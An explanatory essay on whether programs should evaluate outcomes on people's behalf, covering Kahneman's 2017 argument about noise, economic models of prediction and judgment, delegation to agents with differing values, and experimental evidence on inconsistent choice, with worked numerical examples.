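# Should machines evaluate outcomes on people's behalf?

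## Evaluating outcomes as one step of a decision

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Its standard form divides a decision into three steps. Someone estimates how likely each relevant state of the world is, works out how good or bad each possible result would be, and then takes the action that comes out best on average. Computers have done much of the first step for decades, in weather forecasting for instance, and most people accept this, but using them for the second step is more contested.

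Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, rejected the common view that machines may forecast but people must evaluate. He claimed that a program which observes a person's choices would make better choices for that person than the person does. His *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019) is a lightly edited record of these remarks, which he made at a conference in Toronto in September 2017.

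### Prediction, evaluation, choice

The first two steps of a decision are prediction and outcome evaluation, which everyday English does not separate. Prediction means estimating what is true or what will happen, without saying how good it is. Outcome evaluation means deciding how good or bad a possible result is for someone. Some economists call this "judgment", which is confusing because psychologists use the same word for estimates of fact. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for a given person.

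Write x for an action, θ for a state of the world and s for whatever forecast is to hand. Then p(θ | s) is the probability of the state given the forecast, u(x, θ) is the utility of taking action x in that state, and the expected utility of x is

EU(x) = Σ p(θ | s) × u(x, θ), summed over all the states θ.

The third step is to choose the x with the largest EU(x). Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty*, write the same rule with an integral instead of the sum. They also point out that textbook treatments assume u is known, and ask how a decision-maker comes to know it. Better forecasting improves p but does not help the decision-maker learn u.

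Suppose Anna and Ben are each choosing between a hill walk and a museum on Saturday. Both trust the same forecast of a 40% chance of rain. Each rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 100.

| | Dry walk | Wet walk | Museum | Expected utility of the walk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 60 | 70 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 | Walk |
| Ben | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60 | Museum |

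Anna should walk and Ben should not, and neither has made a mistake. They agree about the weather and differ only in how much they mind getting wet. On these numbers Anna does better to walk whenever the chance of rain is below 75%, Ben only when it is below 30%. A weather service can give both of them the 40%. It cannot advise either of them to go without some version of that person's utility function. (The scales are private, incidentally. Anna's 70 and Ben's 70 need not stand for the same amount of enjoyment, and the formula never compares them.)

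### Noise and bias

The table treats Anna's ratings as fixed, but she may rate the museum differently from week to week. Suppose a day there is really worth 70 to her, leaving aside for now how anyone could know that, and she rates it 66, 82, 74, 90 and 78 on five Saturdays.

Her average is 78, which is 8 too high. That is bias, error that leans consistently in one direction. Around the average her answers scatter by −12, 4, −4, 12 and 0. That is noise, variation in someone's answers to the same question that follows no pattern. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the true value. Here the errors are −4, 12, 4, 20 and 8, their squares average 128, and the total splits exactly in two:

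mean squared error = bias² + noise variance, or 128 = 8² + 64.

The split works for any set of answers. Each error is the bias plus a deviation from the average, and the deviations sum to zero, so the cross-term drops out when the errors are squared and averaged. Kahneman called the equation trivial yet extremely important in his interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. It means that reducing noise improves accuracy even if the bias stays the same and nobody knows what it is.

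Noise can also make actual choices worse. With a 40% chance of rain, the walk is worth 84 to Anna and the museum 70, so she should walk every week. She does on four of the five Saturdays, but on the other she rates the museum at 90, goes there instead, and gets 70 rather than 84.

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, cites software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. Most of the excerpt, though, concerns variation between people, such as doctors who disagree about one patient or asylum judges who admit very different shares of applicants. Kahneman told Nesterak that he was mainly interested in this variation between people.

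The distinction matters a good deal for evaluation. Anna and Ben disagree about wet walks, and nobody should want to average that disagreement away. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) make a similar complaint about the book in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*. They come from a research tradition that fits equations to people's judgements, and they divide the variance in one judge's answers into a systematic part, which follows the features of each case, and a remainder that does not. The systematic part is the judge's policy, which reflects goals, values, training and experience. The book classifies it as "stable pattern noise", but Doherty and colleagues reply that differences in policy are often grounds for honest differences of opinion. That seems right for anything a person chooses for themselves. Only the remainder, one person's inconsistency with themselves, is noise in the sense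 that Kahneman's 2017 argument requires.

### The exchange in Toronto

The argument came up almost in passing. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held its first conference on the economics of AI on 13 and 14 September 2017. In their *Introduction* to the conference volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe the event as an attempt to set a research agenda for the next twenty years. Leading economists attended, along with a few pioneers of machine learning, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

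The same three economists organised the event and gave a paper on the first afternoon. They treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction and leave evaluation to people, stating in a footnote the assumption that "only humans can do judgment". Their reason was practical. They wrote that AI at that time had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments, to impute a utility function that resides with humans. This describes the technology of 2017 and leaves open what later machines might do. In the published version, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) keep the assumption but grant in the conclusion that people can also encode judgment in machines. The human-only view has nevertheless lasted. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), a summary of an interview, Agrawal explains that only people can weigh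 values, preferences and trade-offs.

According to the programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Kahneman spoke the next morning as discussant of a paper on behavioural economics by Colin Camerer. He addressed a point from the day before, that humans are unique when it comes to evaluation. He named nobody, but he mentioned that the speakers had used the word "judgment", so he very probably had the organisers' paper in mind. He called evaluation "the utility side of the decision function" and saw no reason to reserve it for humans. He said of the brain that "there is no magic there", and described it as a computer made of meat, extraordinarily efficient and extremely noisy.

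Later that morning the economist Patrick Francois defended a human role on other grounds. *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (Francois 2019) argues that even if machines did every task better, people would still have to decide what the machines should aim for, because a society's values change and no well-defined social objective exists. His argument is about collective goals, while Kahneman's is about one person at a time and can be judged separately.

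1. People's choices are noisy. Someone who faces the same options twice will often respond differently.
2. A program can observe a person's choices and learn from them.
3. The program will be free of the noise. Given the same options it will make the same choice.
4. So the program will choose better for the person than the person does.

In the printed text, Kahneman says that people can build such a program "with AI". In the rough transcript that Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch* published about a week after the talk, he says "even without AI". If the transcript is accurate, he thought the advantage came from consistency alone, and that a simple equation might be enough to achieve it.

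### From less noise to better choices

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises as they stand. Suppose a program averages Anna's five ratings and values the museum at 78 every week. When the chance of rain is 40%, the walk is worth 84, so the program correctly picks it every week, while Anna does so only four times out of five. When the chance of rain is 60%, the walk is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, still better than the museum's true 70. The program still values the museum at 78, so it wrongly picks the museum every week. Anna's ratings vary, so she would correctly choose the walk on two Saturdays out of five, when she rated the museum 66 or 74.

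So the argument needs a further premise, that what remains once the noise is gone is close enough to what is good for the person. Kahneman offered something like this when he held that most human errors are better viewed as random noise than as bias. If that is true of people's evaluations, cases like the wet Saturday will be uncommon and the program will usually do better, but this is a large empirical claim.

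His evidence for it came from a different setting, in which researchers asked clinicians to predict some result many times and then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's predictions. The equation predicted the result better than the clinician did. The clinicians were making forecasts about other people, not choices about their own lives, and the researchers could score every forecast against what later happened. Nobody has a comparable record of what a Saturday at the museum was worth to Anna.

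Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a shooting target seen from behind, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is hidden. A viewer can see how widely the shots scatter, but not whether they centre on the right spot. In a forecasting study, the outcome eventually shows where the bull's-eye was. With a person's own choices, the researcher may never find out. Anna's five ratings alone are enough to compute the average of 78 and the variance of 64, but not to identify the target of 70.

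The first premise is therefore reasonably well supported. Kahneman cited stochastic choice theory, the branch of economics that models choice as partly random, which exists because people's choices vary so much when the options stay the same. He borrowed from the clinicians only the claim that removing this variation helps. In later years he was more guarded. He told Nesterak that intuition may do better than analysis when the only test of a decision is whether one will like the result, as with a poster for the wall, but he still favoured a disciplined process for something with many features, such as a house. The poster finding compares two ways for a person to choose, so it is not direct evidence against using a program. His remark does suggest that he no longer expected more discipline to improve every evaluation.

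### Can, better, should

Three different questions run through the dispute, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one as though it were another.

Contrary to the organisers' assumption, programs could evaluate outcomes for a person, in a modest sense, long before modern AI. Doherty and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment in which forty accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers, each with nineteen attributes. The experimenters fitted an equation to each student's ratings, and the equations also predicted ratings left out of the fitting. Eleven students came back later and tried to pick out their own equation's weights from all forty sets. Seven succeeded, when each had a one in forty chance of guessing correctly. The equations had evidently captured something that the students recognised as their own. However, the jobs were imaginary and had tidy lists of attributes,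 and most of the students did not return for the second session.

Whether a program would evaluate outcomes better than the person depends on what counts as better. One possible standard is revealed preference, which is what a person's choices indicate they want. If each choice settles what was best on that occasion, no program can do better than the person, because any departure from the choice is an error by definition. Kahneman must therefore have had some other standard in mind, perhaps the stable pattern behind the choices. Another possible standard is considered preference, which is what the person would choose after careful thought with the information available at the time. A program might do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

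Kahneman moved quickly from saying that algorithms do better than humans to saying that they should replace humans whenever possible. That conclusion needs little further argument for an insurer or a clinic that wants accurate estimates. But Anna's Saturday is her own, and a program that overrode her choice for her own good would be paternalistic even if it had her utilities exactly right. This objection is much weaker if she delegates the choice to the program. She might sensibly do so even if the program evaluates no better than she does, because she would rather not spend Friday evening thinking about it.

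## Economic models of who should do the evaluating

Working out how good an outcome would be takes time and effort, as Anna's reluctance to spend Friday evening thinking shows. Most of decision theory leaves this out. A person may gain by delegating the work to a program, even one that does it less accurately. How much accuracy the person can give up and still gain depends on how slowly they think and how bad a mistake would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb built a model in which evaluation takes time or effort. Only people evaluate outcomes in their model, but a few lines of algebra are enough to add a program as an alternative.

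### Thinking as a cost

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with credit card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse each transaction, usually without being certain whether it is fraudulent. Besides the probability of fraud, it needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Suppose that paying a thief costs $500. If turning away an honest customer costs $25, the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud passes 25/525, or about 5%. If offended customers tend to leave, and the true cost is $100, the threshold rises to 100/600, or about 17%. Software can supply the probability of fraud, but the bank still needs a figure for the cost of turning away an honest customer.

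The bank's problem differs somewhat from a person's evaluation of outcomes. A bank mostly wants profit, and whether offended customers leave is a factual question it might answer from its own records. *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (Prat, 2019) adds the case of university admissions, where an algorithm may predict an applicant's grades but nobody knows how admitting people with high grades affects the university in the long run. Prat concludes that judgment "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". But much of the difficulty in both cases comes from missing facts about consequences, whereas the dispute with Kahneman is about what remains to be decided once all the facts are known.

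The model itself fits that purer case well. The decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays either R (more than S) or r (less than S) depending on the state of the world. She does not know the risky action's payoff in any state until she has thought about it. Before thinking, she gives probability v to its being R. Agrawal and colleagues assume that vR + (1 − v)r is no more than S, so someone who has not thought plays safe.

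One period of thought about a state reveals its payoff with probability λ. If it fails she can try again in the next period, but each period of delay multiplies whatever she eventually gets by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. When she already knows the state, a plan of thinking until she has the answer and then choosing the better action is worth

λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ) × (vR + (1 − v)S).

The second factor is what she would get if she knew the payoff immediately, and the first is the fraction of that amount left after the delay.

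Suppose Anna has a free week, which is worth 6 to her if she stays at home. Friends have invited her to go sailing, and she knows from a perfect forecast that the wind will be strong. She thinks she is equally likely to love a week of strong wind (10) or be miserable (0). Without further thought, sailing has an expected value of 5, so she would stay at home. If she knew immediately which she would feel, she would sail in half of the cases and stay at home otherwise, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Now suppose each period of thought has a 0.5 chance of settling the matter, and her discount factor is 0.9 per period. Discounting for the delay leaves a fraction 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, of that value, so thinking is worth about 7.3 and is better than staying at home without thinking. If the chance per period were below about 0.23, the fraction would be below 0.75, and thinking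 would be worth less than the 6 she gets by simply staying at home.

This calculation does not depend on who does the thinking, and λ could describe a program as easily as a person. The model assumes that only humans can evaluate; this is not one of its results. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they make the assumption only to the extent that readers take the results to show where humans have the advantage over machines. Their reason is the practical one already mentioned, the limits of AI at the time. The model is therefore not evidence for or against Kahneman's view.

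Anna also forgets what she has learned by thinking as soon as she has decided. In a companion paper, *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (2018), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have people discover payoffs through experience instead.

### What a forecast adds

Take the forecast away, and let the wind be strong or light with even odds. Anna now has two payoffs to find out, one for each wind, and either could be 10 or 0. She can stay at home without thinking. She can think about one wind, go if she would enjoy it, and take her chances with the other. Or, having found that she would enjoy the first, she can go on to think about the second before deciding. The table applies Agrawal and colleagues' formulas to her case for different speeds of thought. (The gains in the last column come from the unrounded figures.)

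| Chance per period of settling a payoff | Best plan without a forecast | Worth | Worth with a forecast | Gain from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Stay at home, no thought | 6.00 | 6.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | Think about one wind | 6.14 | 7.27 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | One or both, equally good | 6.33 | 7.50 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 | Think about both if need be | 6.73 | 7.80 | 1.07 |
| 1.0 | Think about both if need be | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

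A forecast is worthless here without any thought. If Anna is told that the wind will be strong but has no idea whether she likes strong wind, she stays at home and gets the same 6 as before. The forecast helps by sparing her from thinking about a wind that will not blow. Up to a chance of 0.6, the better she is at evaluating, the more she gains from the forecast, so economists call the two complements. Above 0.6 they become substitutes, and each makes the other less valuable. A quick thinker is ready to consider both winds even without a forecast, so extra speed helps her with both winds if she has no forecast, but with only one if she does.

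Agrawal and colleagues prove more generally that prediction and evaluation are complements unless evaluation is so quick that an unaided person would be willing to think through both states. At the other extreme, when thinking is too slow to be worth starting, neither adds anything. They therefore expect cheap forecasts to make evaluation more valuable in most cases, and Prat reads them as predicting a rise in demand for it. That seems right, but the theorem applies whoever does the evaluating, so cheap forecasts would also raise the value of a program that could evaluate.

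### A program that answers at once

This part extends the work of Agrawal and colleagues with a comparison they do not make. It returns to the week when the forecast is certain and supposes that a program has learned something about Anna's tastes. The program gives her an immediate answer about whether she would enjoy the sailing, and that answer is wrong with probability q whether or not she would enjoy it.

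If she would enjoy it, the program sends her with probability 1 − q, for 10, and otherwise keeps her at home, for 6. On average that is 10 − 4q. If she would hate it, the program keeps her at home with probability 1 − q, for 6, and otherwise sends her, for 0. That is 6 − 6q. The two cases are equally likely, so following the program is worth

0.5 × (10 − 4q) + 0.5 × (6 − 6q) = 8 − 5q.

Anna gets about 7.3 from thinking for herself. The program does better if its error rate q is below about 0.15, even though her own answer is always right once she reaches it. The threshold depends heavily on her speed. If she has a 0.9 chance of settling the matter in each period, the program has to be wrong less than 2% of the time. If her chance is 0.25, it can be wrong up to 37% of the time. If her chance is below 0.23, she would not think at all, and the program only has to beat staying at home, which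 it does with any error rate under 40%.

She loses 6 from a miserable week and 4 from missing a good one. A program that never sent her on a bad trip could make her miss about 36% of the good ones and still do as well as her own thinking.

Kahneman complained that people's answers are noisy, but the model assumes that every completed thought is correct. Suppose instead that Anna reaches the wrong answer one time in ten. Thinking is then worth 0.91 × 7.5, or about 6.8, and the program does better with any error rate below about 0.24. Noise therefore strengthens the case for the program, though speed alone may be enough to justify using it. Estimating q requires some standard for what the week was really worth to her, which is the hidden target again. And if Anna checks each of the program's answers by thinking the question through, she spends the time that delegation was supposed to save.

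### Delegating what one could do better

A shortage of attention can have the same effect even when the machine does no evaluating. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) consider a person responsible for many decisions. A machine forecasts the state in each one, and its forecast determines the action unless someone intervenes. Evaluation here means noticing a hidden benefit or cost that the usual payoffs leave out. The more decisions the person watches, the less likely she is to notice a hidden cost in any one of them.

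In one economic model, a person provably does best by watching the decisions where hidden factors matter most and leaving the rest to the machine, including some where her input would have improved the result. In an invented example, five decisions have hidden losses of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Her chance of catching each loss she watches for is 0.9 if she watches only the largest, and it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4 as she adds the others in order. Watching three decisions prevents an average loss of 0.7 × 24 = 16.8, while watching four prevents only 0.55 × 28 = 15.4. She should therefore stop at three, even though her attention would have improved the fourth decision.

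Agrawal and colleagues borrow from research on managers and their subordinates to say that the person keeps formal authority over all five decisions while the machine has real authority over two. This bears on the claim that people will go on doing the evaluating, because they may keep the right to evaluate but sensibly not use it. The result gives no reason to think that the machine evaluates well, since nobody looks for hidden drawbacks in the decisions the person ignores. If high-stakes decisions become more common, she should watch a narrower range of decisions more closely.

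The same paper finds that forecasts change which kind of evaluation is useful. Without a forecast, a person chooses the safe option and changes her mind only if she discovers a hidden benefit to taking the risk. If a forecast predicts good conditions, she plans to take the risk and changes her mind only if she discovers a hidden cost. As forecasts improve, skill at spotting drawbacks becomes more valuable and skill at spotting opportunities matters less.

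In their conclusion, Agrawal and colleagues consider machines that learn to predict human judgment. Each time a person steps in because of a hidden cost, the machine gains an example. With enough examples, it can infer when such costs arise and stop recommending the risky action. They see several obstacles. Some events, such as presidential elections, happen too rarely to learn from. People may refuse to share their data. Employees who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to sabotage its training. This last problem mostly disappears when the program serves the person who trains it. Rarity remains a problem, and it is worst for choices such as whom to marry or whether to emigrate, which people make a few times at most.

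They also mention the view that human judgment is so flawed that less of it would be better. They reply only that judgment is accurate in their model, and leave open whether machine prediction would correct people's biases or make them worse.

The longer 2019 chapter suggests how people and machines might divide the work in the meantime. In common situations, people already know the best action and can program a machine to take it. Where no forecast can tell situations apart, the best option is a fixed default, which a machine can also apply. People evaluate the cases in between, where a forecast exists but nobody has yet worked out how to act on it. Agrawal and colleagues add that others can study how people evaluate these cases and program the answers, so people need not keep doing it.

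### Where the economists stood in 2025

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (July 2025), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide evaluation into two skills. Payoff judgment is knowing which action suits a given state, and opportunity judgment is noticing that something is worth starting or improving. Payoff judgment is closer to outcome evaluation. In their example, a doctor with an AI diagnostic tool gains little from a better diagnosis if she cannot tell which treatment it calls for. Their model implies that better tools always make opportunity judgment more valuable, and that they also make payoff judgment more valuable unless people respond by cutting their own effort so far that they succeed less often.

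The paper also examines when a fully automated system outperforms a person with a tool. It argues that because people have to specify an automated system's judgment in advance, the system cannot adapt to an unusual case as a person would. The model represents this by setting the system's ability in each kind of judgment to a fraction of the person's, with a maximum of 1. This only partly relaxes the old assumption, since machines can now evaluate but, by definition, never better than the person.

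That limit matters a great deal. If a person finds a further improvement with probability 0.8 in each round, and the discount factor is again 0.9, the paper's formula implies that a system that finds 10% fewer improvements has to earn about 40% more from each one to break even, because missed opportunities compound over the rounds. If the system found 10% more, which the definition forbids, it could earn about a third less from each and still break even. The economists credit automated systems with consistency only in carrying out the work, whereas Kahneman claimed that consistency improves the evaluation.

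They also argue that better tools may make full automation less attractive, since a tool helps the person achieve more. This follows if the tool improves and the automated system doesn't, but it is less convincing if the same technical progress improves both.

The three have expressed different views in interviews. In August 2025, Agrawal still held that only people can weigh values. In UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, Gans describes weighing the nuisance of carrying an umbrella on a dry day against the misery of getting wet, and calls this "uniquely human". In *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, Bryan and Gans (2026) still model AI as making a coarse prediction, which people then check and combine with other information.

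Goldfarb concedes more in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, a Justified Posteriors podcast interview, agreeing that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgment, so that people move on to higher-level questions. (Goldfarb credits the idea to Prat's comment, although the published comment argues nearly the opposite.) But Goldfarb adds that the data may never be sufficient, that tastes change, and that nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice. When a host objected that humans can't observe this either, Goldfarb agreed.

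Goldfarb says that a machine meant to help people, however capable, needs them in order to know what they want. This treats people as the source of information about their own preferences, which is a more modest claim than saying that only people can evaluate. Kahneman's program, which learns from a person's choices, relies on people in this way. Goldfarb also warns organisations that when they choose an AI supplier, they delegate some of the decision about what matters to that supplier. The same presumably applies to someone who lets a company's program plan her week.

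### An agent with different values

A program's evaluations will never match a person's exactly. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of how much mismatch the person should tolerate. The paper notes that people already delegate to agents who want somewhat different things, such as a financial adviser who charges fees that the client would rather not pay. Whether this is sensible depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and what range of options it has, which the paper calls its reach.

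In one of their examples, an adviser's accuracy outweighs a difference in values. A box holds a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225, with equal probability. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so the owner leaves it shut and gets nothing. An adviser can look into a second box, which rules out one of the four amounts, and then decide whether to open the first. But the adviser values money by its square root, so the loss counts as −20 and the largest gain as 15, and the adviser opens the box in some cases where the owner would not. Letting the adviser decide is still worth about $23 on average. An adviser with the same information and the owner's values would be worth about $29, so the difference in values costs about $6. Herrmann and colleagues then add a $50 fee and conclude that the owner should still delegate, but in expected dollars the fee exceeds the $23 gain.

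An adviser's different values can also outweigh its better information. In a similar example, the box holds −5, 3 or 8, and the owner gets 2 on average by always opening it. An adviser who could look into another box and shared the owner's values would raise this average to 2.33. Herrmann and colleagues' adviser overvalues opening by 4 half of the time and undervalues it by 3 the other half, which reduces the average to 1.92. The information raises the average by 0.33, but the difference in values lowers it by 0.42.

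Access to different options can matter even when two parties have the same beliefs and values. In a third example, one party has access to three boxes and the other to the same three plus two better ones. If each party meets one of its boxes at random and opens it only when it expects to gain by doing so, the first gets about 0.67 on average and the second 1.9. The first should be willing to delegate even if the second keeps 1, since the remaining 0.9 is still more than 0.67. It is even worth delegating to an agent who is trying to do harm if the agent's worst option is better than the person's best. However, access to more options may also include much worse ones.

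Herrmann and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Dorst and others to show when a person should delegate every possible decision to an agent that shares her values. She should be willing to do so only if she totally trusts the agent's expectations, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t herself. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the condition is stricter when values may differ. If she learned the agent's exact beliefs and values, she would have to adopt its ranking of the options. Roughly, this is because if they would still rank even one pair of options in opposite ways, she should keep the choice between those two.

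Much less is required for a single type of decision. Suppose someone will accept or refuse a bet on rain at a price she does not yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Her agent will forecast either 60% or 40%, and she believes these forecasts are far too cautious because it always rains when the forecast is 60% and never when it is 40%. She should let the agent decide, whatever the price. It will sometimes refuse a bet that she would have accepted had she heard its forecast, but it will never leave her worse off than deciding alone.

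The same contrast appears in Anna's case. A program that misjudges her tastes is in effect an agent with slightly different values. An error rate of 10% is good enough for the sailing week, where the threshold was about 15%. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of 0, the program yields 8 − 55q and beats her own thinking only if its error rate is below about 1.3%. At 10% it yields 2.5, well below the 6 from staying at home. She can reasonably let it choose her holidays but not her medical treatment.

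Herrmann and colleagues assume that a person's utilities are fixed and that she acts on them consistently, so in their theory an agent can know more than she does but cannot have a better idea of what is good for her. They suggest that she could learn when to delegate by sometimes letting the agent decide, sometimes deciding herself, and comparing the results. In their preliminary simulations, this method settles on the better policy. They expect it to be less useful as the stakes rise, because she may get only one attempt. She must also be able to tell afterwards how good each result was, and give much the same answer if asked again.

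## How inconsistent people are about what they want

Kahneman's first premise, that people's choices are noisy, is true, and economists and psychologists have tested it since the mid-twentieth century. But people mostly switch between options they value about equally, so it matters little which one they take. Researchers also disagree about whether switching is a mistake. Some people do it on purpose, and others may have no settled preference to depart from.

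### Asking the same question again

In the usual experiment, people choose between two gambles for money, answer other questions, and later meet the same pair again without warning. They know the odds and prizes and see no results until the end, so they have no new information when the pair returns. Even so, they sometimes choose differently. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) traces this finding to a 1969 experiment in which Amos Tversky presented ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, and many participants gave different answers to the same question.

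Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of gambles and asked them to choose from each pair three times. They paid for only one decision, picked at random, so that nobody had a reason to spread bets across the repetitions. Overall, 90% of the students changed their choice on at least one pair. In six of the pairs one gamble was clearly better, and no more than 6% of the students switched on any one of these. The other four pairs were harder. For example, one offered a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer gamble that paid between 32 and 56. On each hard pair, between 39% and 51% of the students switched.

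The figure of 90% makes people look more erratic than they are, because a single switch is enough to count. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025), 103 students in Zurich chose four times from each of 37 pairs. Nearly all of them (97%) switched at least once, but in 81% of cases a student made the same choice from a pair all four times. The published counts imply that about 6% of answers differed from the student's usual answer to that question. Students switched on 50% of the hard pairs from the earlier experiment, 1.5% of the easy ones, and 16% of thirty new pairs, most of which were of intermediate difficulty.

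Choices between gambles depend on people's attitudes to risk as well as on how they evaluate outcomes. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring evaluation alone. Participants read about two patients who needed a kidney and chose who should get the only one available. In the larger of the paper's two studies, 82 people answered sixty such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared twice in every session. Almost everyone agreed on three of these six, and people gave their own usual answer to them at least 99% of the time. On the other three, people disagreed with each other, and they gave their own usual answer 86% to 88% of the time. In one of those three, one patient would gain 25 years of life, while the other would gain 20 but had waited longer and could work more afterwards.

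Some people were much more consistent than others, and people changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult. They rarely noticed a slip at the time. A window asked them to confirm each choice, and they changed it in fewer than 2% of cases. These decisions were about strangers, and people may be more or less consistent about their own lives.

### What a random error costs

Economists usually describe such behaviour with a random utility model, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927. Suppose option A is truly better for someone than option B, by an amount d. At the moment of choice, a random term raises or lowers how good each option seems, and the person takes whichever seems better. She therefore chooses A whenever d + ε is above zero, where ε is the difference between the two random terms. A common assumption is that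 ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose width depends on a scale s. This gives the logit formula

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s)).

If the options are equally good, she picks each one half the time. As d grows relative to s, she picks A more often, which fits the contrast between hard and easy questions.

The formula also gives the cost of the noise. She picks the worse option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(d/s)) and loses d when she does, so her average loss is

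d / (1 + exp(d/s)).

As d grows, she errs less often but loses more each time she does. Her average loss per choice peaks at about 0.28s, when d is about 1.28s and she errs 22% of the time.

In the example of Anna's Saturdays, if s is 5 points on her scale of 0 to 100, ε has a standard deviation of about 9, close to the 8 in her museum ratings.

| True gap between the options | Chance of taking the worse one | Average loss if the variation is error | Average loss from a fixed choice if her tastes really vary |
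|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.45 | 2.99 |
| 3 | 35% | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| 6.4 | 22% | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| 14 | 5.7% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.25% | 0.07 | 0.01 |

If the variation is error, a program that removed all of it would save her at most 1.4 points per choice. When the chance of rain is 40%, the walk and the museum are 14 points apart, and the program would save her 0.8 points.

The last column is based on another interpretation of the same model. Economists often treat the random term as a real change in what the person wants, caused by mood, company or new information. If Anna is tired on some Saturdays, the museum may be better for her on those days. A program that has no information about her mood and always chooses the walk will make mistakes that she would not have made. On average, it leaves her worse off by s × ln(1 + exp(−d/s)), which reaches 0.69s when the two options are equally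 good on average. This is more than twice the most that a program could benefit her if the variation were error. We can't tell from her choices alone which interpretation is right, because both give the same probabilities. Changes of mood probably don't explain why people give different answers minutes apart in a laboratory, but they could plausibly explain different choices on Saturdays weeks apart.

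Even if the variation is all error, small losses can add up. Someone who loses 1 point on each of ten minor choices a week loses 520 points in a year, more than five times the difference between Anna's worst and best possible Saturday. Frequent choices also give a program the most to learn from, so Kahneman's proposal looks most practical for them. Losses can also grow with the number of options. If Anna chooses among twenty, with one best and the others equally inferior, the largest average loss under the same model is about 1.5s instead of 0.28s.

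The logit formula may also understate rare, large errors. It implies that with a gap of 100 Anna would take the worse option about twice in a billion choices, but people misread forms and tick the wrong box far more often. Economists call a slip a "tremble" if its probability does not depend on the stakes. If that probability is 1%, the average loss is d/100, which grows with d without limit. In one of the kidney questions, one patient would gain 20 years and the other 5. Almost everyone favoured the first, but people departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time. Counting only years of life, that is an average loss of 0.15 years, or nearly eight weeks, per decision.

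### Choosing differently on purpose

Later in the session, Agranov and Ortoleva told their students that each question would come up three times in a row. Anyone who had switched because of a passing mood or a lapse of memory should have stopped, yet 71% still switched on at least one pair, again almost always a hard one. They took a median of seven seconds over a hard question the first time and two seconds over each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, so they were probably not thinking it through again. Afterwards, 79% of those who switched said they had done so deliberately. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". In another part of the experiment, 29% of the students paid a token, worth five cents, at least once to have the computer toss a coin for them.

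Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin to choose between two options is pointless, because a mixture of the two can never be worth more than the better one. But it can make sense for someone who is torn between two ways of evaluating the options. Suppose Anna is choosing between a walk and a museum on Saturday. On one view she rates the walk at 90 and the museum at 30, and on another she rates them the other way round. If she is cautious and judges each plan by its lower rating, the walk and the museum are each worth 30 to her. A coin toss between them is worth 60 on either view, so she prefers to toss. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a theory of this kind. On this account, a program that always made the same choice would deny Anna the coin toss she wanted, though it could just as easily toss the coin for her.

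Raising the stakes did not reduce switching either. When Agranov and Ortoleva put one of the hard questions to 26 other students for ten times as much money, half of them switched, compared with 45% before. If noise had a fixed size in dollars, making the gap between the options ten times as wide should have cut switching sharply. Either the students were randomising on purpose, or the noise grows with the stakes. If it grows, so does the ceiling of 0.28s, and noise in major decisions may be more harmful than the table suggests.

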